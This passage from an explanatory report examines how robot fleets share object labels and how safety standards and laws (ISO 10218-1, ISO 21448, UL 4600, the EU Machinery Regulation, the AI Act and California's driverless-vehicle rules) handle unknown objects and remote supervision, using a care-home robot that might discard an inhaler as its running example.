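An operator can correct a label only if it knows where the label came from. A useful record would include the original picture, the person who answered, the robot's own guess and every model trained on the label. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* keeps a more limited record, marking data with the process that produced it so that after a crash it does not pair one process's movements with another's camera images. This was necessary because faults occurred every 22 minutes on average in the 96-robot run. The marking does not protect against a person who gives the wrong answer.

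How easily the operator can withdraw a faulty label depends on how the robots shared it. The operator can delete a database entry or remove a module, but cannot simply remove one label from retrained or merged weights. It then has to restore an earlier model, which also loses everything learned since, or train again without the faulty examples. Withdrawing a label does not undo what a robot has already done because of it, such as throwing away an inhaler.

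#### Releasing a label in stages

Staged release limits the damage while people look for mistakes. Suppose a new label is wrong and staff notice one in 50 wrongly handled inhalers. If ten robots use the label for five days and mishandle 100 inhalers, there is an 87% chance that somebody notices at least one mistake. Releasing the label to all 1,000 robots would cause 2,000 mistakes on the first day and produce about 40 reports. The trial homes need to have inhalers, because otherwise five days without reports would not be evidence that the label is right.

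The evidence for these checks is limited. In Young and colleagues' microwave example, agreement between views corrected a label, but the views came from one robot's camera. Mancini and colleagues had a person verify the keyword but did not measure how often that person was wrong. The fleet experiments tested movements, so they do not show how a wrong object name would spread or how quickly an operator could stop it.

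In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the 16-robot fleet had a success rate of 86.7% when the robots received a new model every 500 training steps, compared with 80.0% when they received one every 1,500 steps and 75.0% when they received one every 100. Sharing updates as fast as possible may therefore not be best, even when all the data are correct.

### When a category does not transfer

Even when an object is labelled correctly, another robot may fail to recognise it. A camera at table height sees an inhaler from the side, whereas one on a tall robot may see only the top of the canister. In the 96-robot experiment, the model worked on robots that had not contributed data, which suggests that learning can transfer despite small differences between robots. But that experiment used a single type of robot, and Liu and colleagues used a single type of arm, so neither shows that learning would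 transfer to a robot with a different camera or body.

Differences between grippers matter when robots share how to handle an object. A stored grip for a cup's handle is useful to a robot with two fingers but not to one with a suction pad. A robot that squeezes an inhaler in the wrong place could release a dose. It is safer to share the object's shape and fragile parts, and let each robot work out its own grip.

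The same word can also mean different things in different places. In some British homes a "beaker" is a child's plastic cup, but a robot that searches the web for the word may download pictures of laboratory glassware. The right action also depends on the place. A care home may want an inhaler left beside its owner, while a pharmacy that handles returned medicines may want it put in a disposal container.

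It would therefore make sense to store an object's name separately from what a robot should do with it. The fleet could share "this is an inhaler" after several people had checked it, and each site could decide what its robots do with inhalers. Until a site has decided, its robots should recognise inhalers and leave them where they are.

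## What safety standards and regulations require

The main safety standards and laws for robots and driverless vehicles set no limit on the share of unknown objects that a machine may miss. Factory standards avoid the problem by having the robot stop no matter what the object is. Newer laws require human supervision of some machines but largely leave manufacturers to show that the supervision works. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, though following one is often the easiest way to show that a product complies with a law.

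### Stopping for anything in the protected zone

A factory robot can stop for something in its workspace without knowing what it is. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*, 2025), lists functions that include a protective stop and "speed and separation monitoring", in which the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches. Safety scanners or light curtains can guard the workspace instead of a fence (Machine Design, *Warning! Explicit Content*, 2025). A light curtain is a row of light beams, and the robot stops when anything breaks one.

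The robot has to react early enough to stop before anyone reaches it. Suppose a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm about 0.25 metres. With 0.2 metres added for sensor error and reach, the robot must start reacting when the person is about 1.1 metres away. If it moves at half the speed and brakes in half the time, 0.7 metres is enough, so it makes sense for the robot to slow down before it has to stop.

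The reliability of these safety functions can be measured. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the 2025 edition puts very weak robots in a separate class, whose controls usually need to reach "performance level b". Under a companion standard, ISO 13849-1, this means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. Nothing comparable exists for recognising objects, and the best detector in the everyday-scene test described earlier missed 61% of the unknown objects.

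Relying on this approach would make the robot much less useful in a care home. With a stopping distance of 1.1 metres, it could not clear a table while residents were sitting there. It also has to touch cups and plates, so it cannot stop for everything in its path. If it ignores things that belong on the table, it has to tell a cup from a hand, and safety depends on recognition again. The robot could instead work close to people if its force were limited so that a collision would not hurt them. But none of these functions would stop it from dropping the inhaler in the bin, because they only control its speed, its force and its distance from people.

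On a road, stopping for everything would mean braking for plastic bags, and a stopped car can cause a crash.

ISO 10218-1 does not cover the care-home robot. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), it excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, is closer to the inhaler problem because it treats incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard in their own right.

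### Hazards the designers did not think of

A car can cause harm even when every part works as designed, for instance if its camera software cannot recognise an overturned lorry. ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses both inadequate performance and incomplete specifications. If the standard's method were applied to the care-home robot, classifying an inhaler as a bottle would be inadequate performance, and the lack of any decision about what the robot should do with medicine would be a gap in the specification.

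The standard divides scenarios into four groups:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the designers | A cup in good light | A full glass near the table's edge |
| Unknown to the designers | A new style of napkin | An inhaler beside a cup |

Designers reduce known hazards by changing the system or limiting where it operates. They look for unknown ones through varied tests, simulation and trials in realistic conditions. When the inhaler turns up in a trial, it becomes a known hazard they can address. They can never show that no unknown hazards remain, so they set a criterion for acceptable risk and collect evidence that the system meets it.

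Showing that a robot's error rate is acceptable can take a lot of evidence. Suppose a care home will accept one mishandled object per 1,000 tables. If the true rate were exactly that, the robot would have about a 5% chance of clearing 3,000 tables without a mistake (0.999 to the power 3,000). A run of 3,000 faultless tables is therefore good evidence that the rate is lower for that home and software version, provided that someone checks both the table and the bin for mistakes.

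UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe. The developer must describe the perception system's categories and deal with objects that fit none of them. For the care-home robot, the claim might be that it does not throw medicine away, and the supporting argument might be that it leaves alone anything outside its six categories. The evidence would have to include how often the robot gives unknown objects a familiar label, and a high rate would undermine the argument. UL 4600 also calls for measurements during use that can reveal wrong assumptions in the safety case, such as the number of personal belongings that staff find in the bin. The standard does not set a pass mark for any of these measurements.

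### The EU's rule on supervising mobile machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, becomes generally applicable in January 2027. It contains the most specific binding provision on remote supervision of robots. The provision covers "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines that can perform their essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function with these features:

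- It gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement in its working area.
- It alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- It lets the supervisor only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- It allows these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and the protective devices are working.
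- If it is not active, the machine cannot operate.

The alert requirement is the closest these rules come to a duty to notice the unknown, because an inhaler on a table could be an unforeseen situation. But nothing triggers an alert if the robot confidently classifies the inhaler as a bottle, and the provision does not set the share of unforeseen situations the robot must detect. The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch all the time, and the provision sets no deadline for a response.

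The limit on the supervisor's actions suits an arrangement like John Deere's, in which people look at pictures and decide whether the machine may restart, although the regulation excludes agricultural tractors that fall under a separate EU law. It is less clear how the limit applies to a remote helper who tells a robot, "That's an inhaler, so leave it by the cup." A manufacturer could argue that this answer is information rather than an order, or that it passes through a different system. A nurse standing beside the robot is not a remote supervisor, so the limit should not restrict her answers.

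The regulation also requires the machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even while it follows remote orders. Depending on the risk assessment, it must work in an enclosed zone, detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or do both. Neither the enclosed zone, which is the factory approach, nor obstacle detection requires the machine to identify an object. An inhaler on the table does not obstruct the robot, so the robot could comply and still throw the inhaler away.

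The regulation would probably cover a mobile robot sold to a care home, but it might not cover one sold for private homes, because it excludes some household appliances intended for domestic use.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the AI Act's human oversight duty, which applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override its output, bring it to a safe stop, and stay aware of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust in AI outputs.

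Article 14 therefore relies on a person to notice the mistake. It does not require the system to detect when it cannot handle a situation and ask for help. It does require at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses, but it has no such rule for identifying objects.

How the Act applies to robots changed in 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It also removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. The European Commission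 must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission publishes them, manufacturers cannot know what the human oversight requirements for a moving machine will be.

Even then, the requirements may not apply to the software that names objects. According to the amendment's introduction, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation, convenience or efficiency do not count. A classifier that sorts cups from bottles seems to be automation, while a detector added to stop the robot from discarding medicine seems to qualify as a safety component. Adding the detector could therefore give the developer more legal duties, unless the whole robot counts as high-risk for another reason.

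### Rules for driverless vehicles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. A background paper by the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. California is unusual in regulating the people who respond when a vehicle asks for help, though licensing and training do not guarantee that their responses are correct.

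Since 1 July 2026, manufacturers have also had to maintain a dedicated emergency response line, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. A firefighter who calls about a car must therefore be able to reach a human. This duty is separate from having someone available when a car requests help, and the San Francisco power cut showed that both kinds of request can surge at the same time.

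The rules also expand reporting of system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Immobilisation reports should help outsiders see how often stopping causes a problem, although they do not include the number of questions an assistant answered before the car got stuck. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that the department can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it. The DMV therefore does not need to set an error rate in advance to respond to a fleet that keeps making the same mistake.

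No equivalent federal rule covers remote assistance, though Senator Markey's planned bill would include reporting requirements. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed chapters on topics such as emergency responders and safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance* (2026). The agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

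In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, will apply in countries that belong to the underlying agreement and have not opted out, under the procedure in a United Nations notice (2026). The drafters relied more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

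The same reports show that it is hard to specify what a vehicle must respond to. One participant proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a driving system may encounter, in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

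UN rules on remote assistance are largely unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", and describes a proposal to define monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. The working group's plans, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, list remote assistance among the subjects the original texts did not address.

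### How the rules compare

| Rule | Status | Must the machine detect that it does not know? | Must a human be reachable? | Is a performance level set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Voluntary standard | No, it stops for anything in the zone | No | Yes, for the safety controls |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Designers must look for unknown hazards | No | Developers set their own criterion |
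| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | The safety case must deal with unfamiliar objects | Only if the safety case relies on one | No fixed level |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, generally applicable from January 2027 | Partly, through alerts about unforeseen situations | Supervisory function must be active where relevant, with no response deadline | No, for recognition or answers |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, people must be able to notice problems | People must be able to oversee the system in use | No |
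| AI requirements for EU machinery | Required by law but not yet written, due by August 2028 | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| California DMV rules | Law | Left to the manufacturer's safety case | Yes, for emergency services | Training and licensing, with no error rate for answers |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted, binding only where countries apply it | Mainly a matter for the safety case | Remote assistance left for later work | Few strict pass marks |
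| NHTSA guidance | Voluntary, in preparation | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Senator Markey's bill | Proposal | Not its announced purpose | Not its announced purpose | Would require reporting |

Regulators have good reason to hesitate over a single pass mark for unknown objects. The result depends on which objects the testers choose, and a developer who knows the list can train the robot on it. A care home could avoid this by choosing the objects itself and keeping them secret until the test. If it drew 59 unfamiliar objects at random from things that residents and visitors bring in, and the robot asked about or left alone every one, the home could be about 95% confident that the robot mishandles fewer than one in 20 such objects. That error rate would still be far too high for medicines, so the home would need a larger test or a rule that keeps the robot away from medicines.
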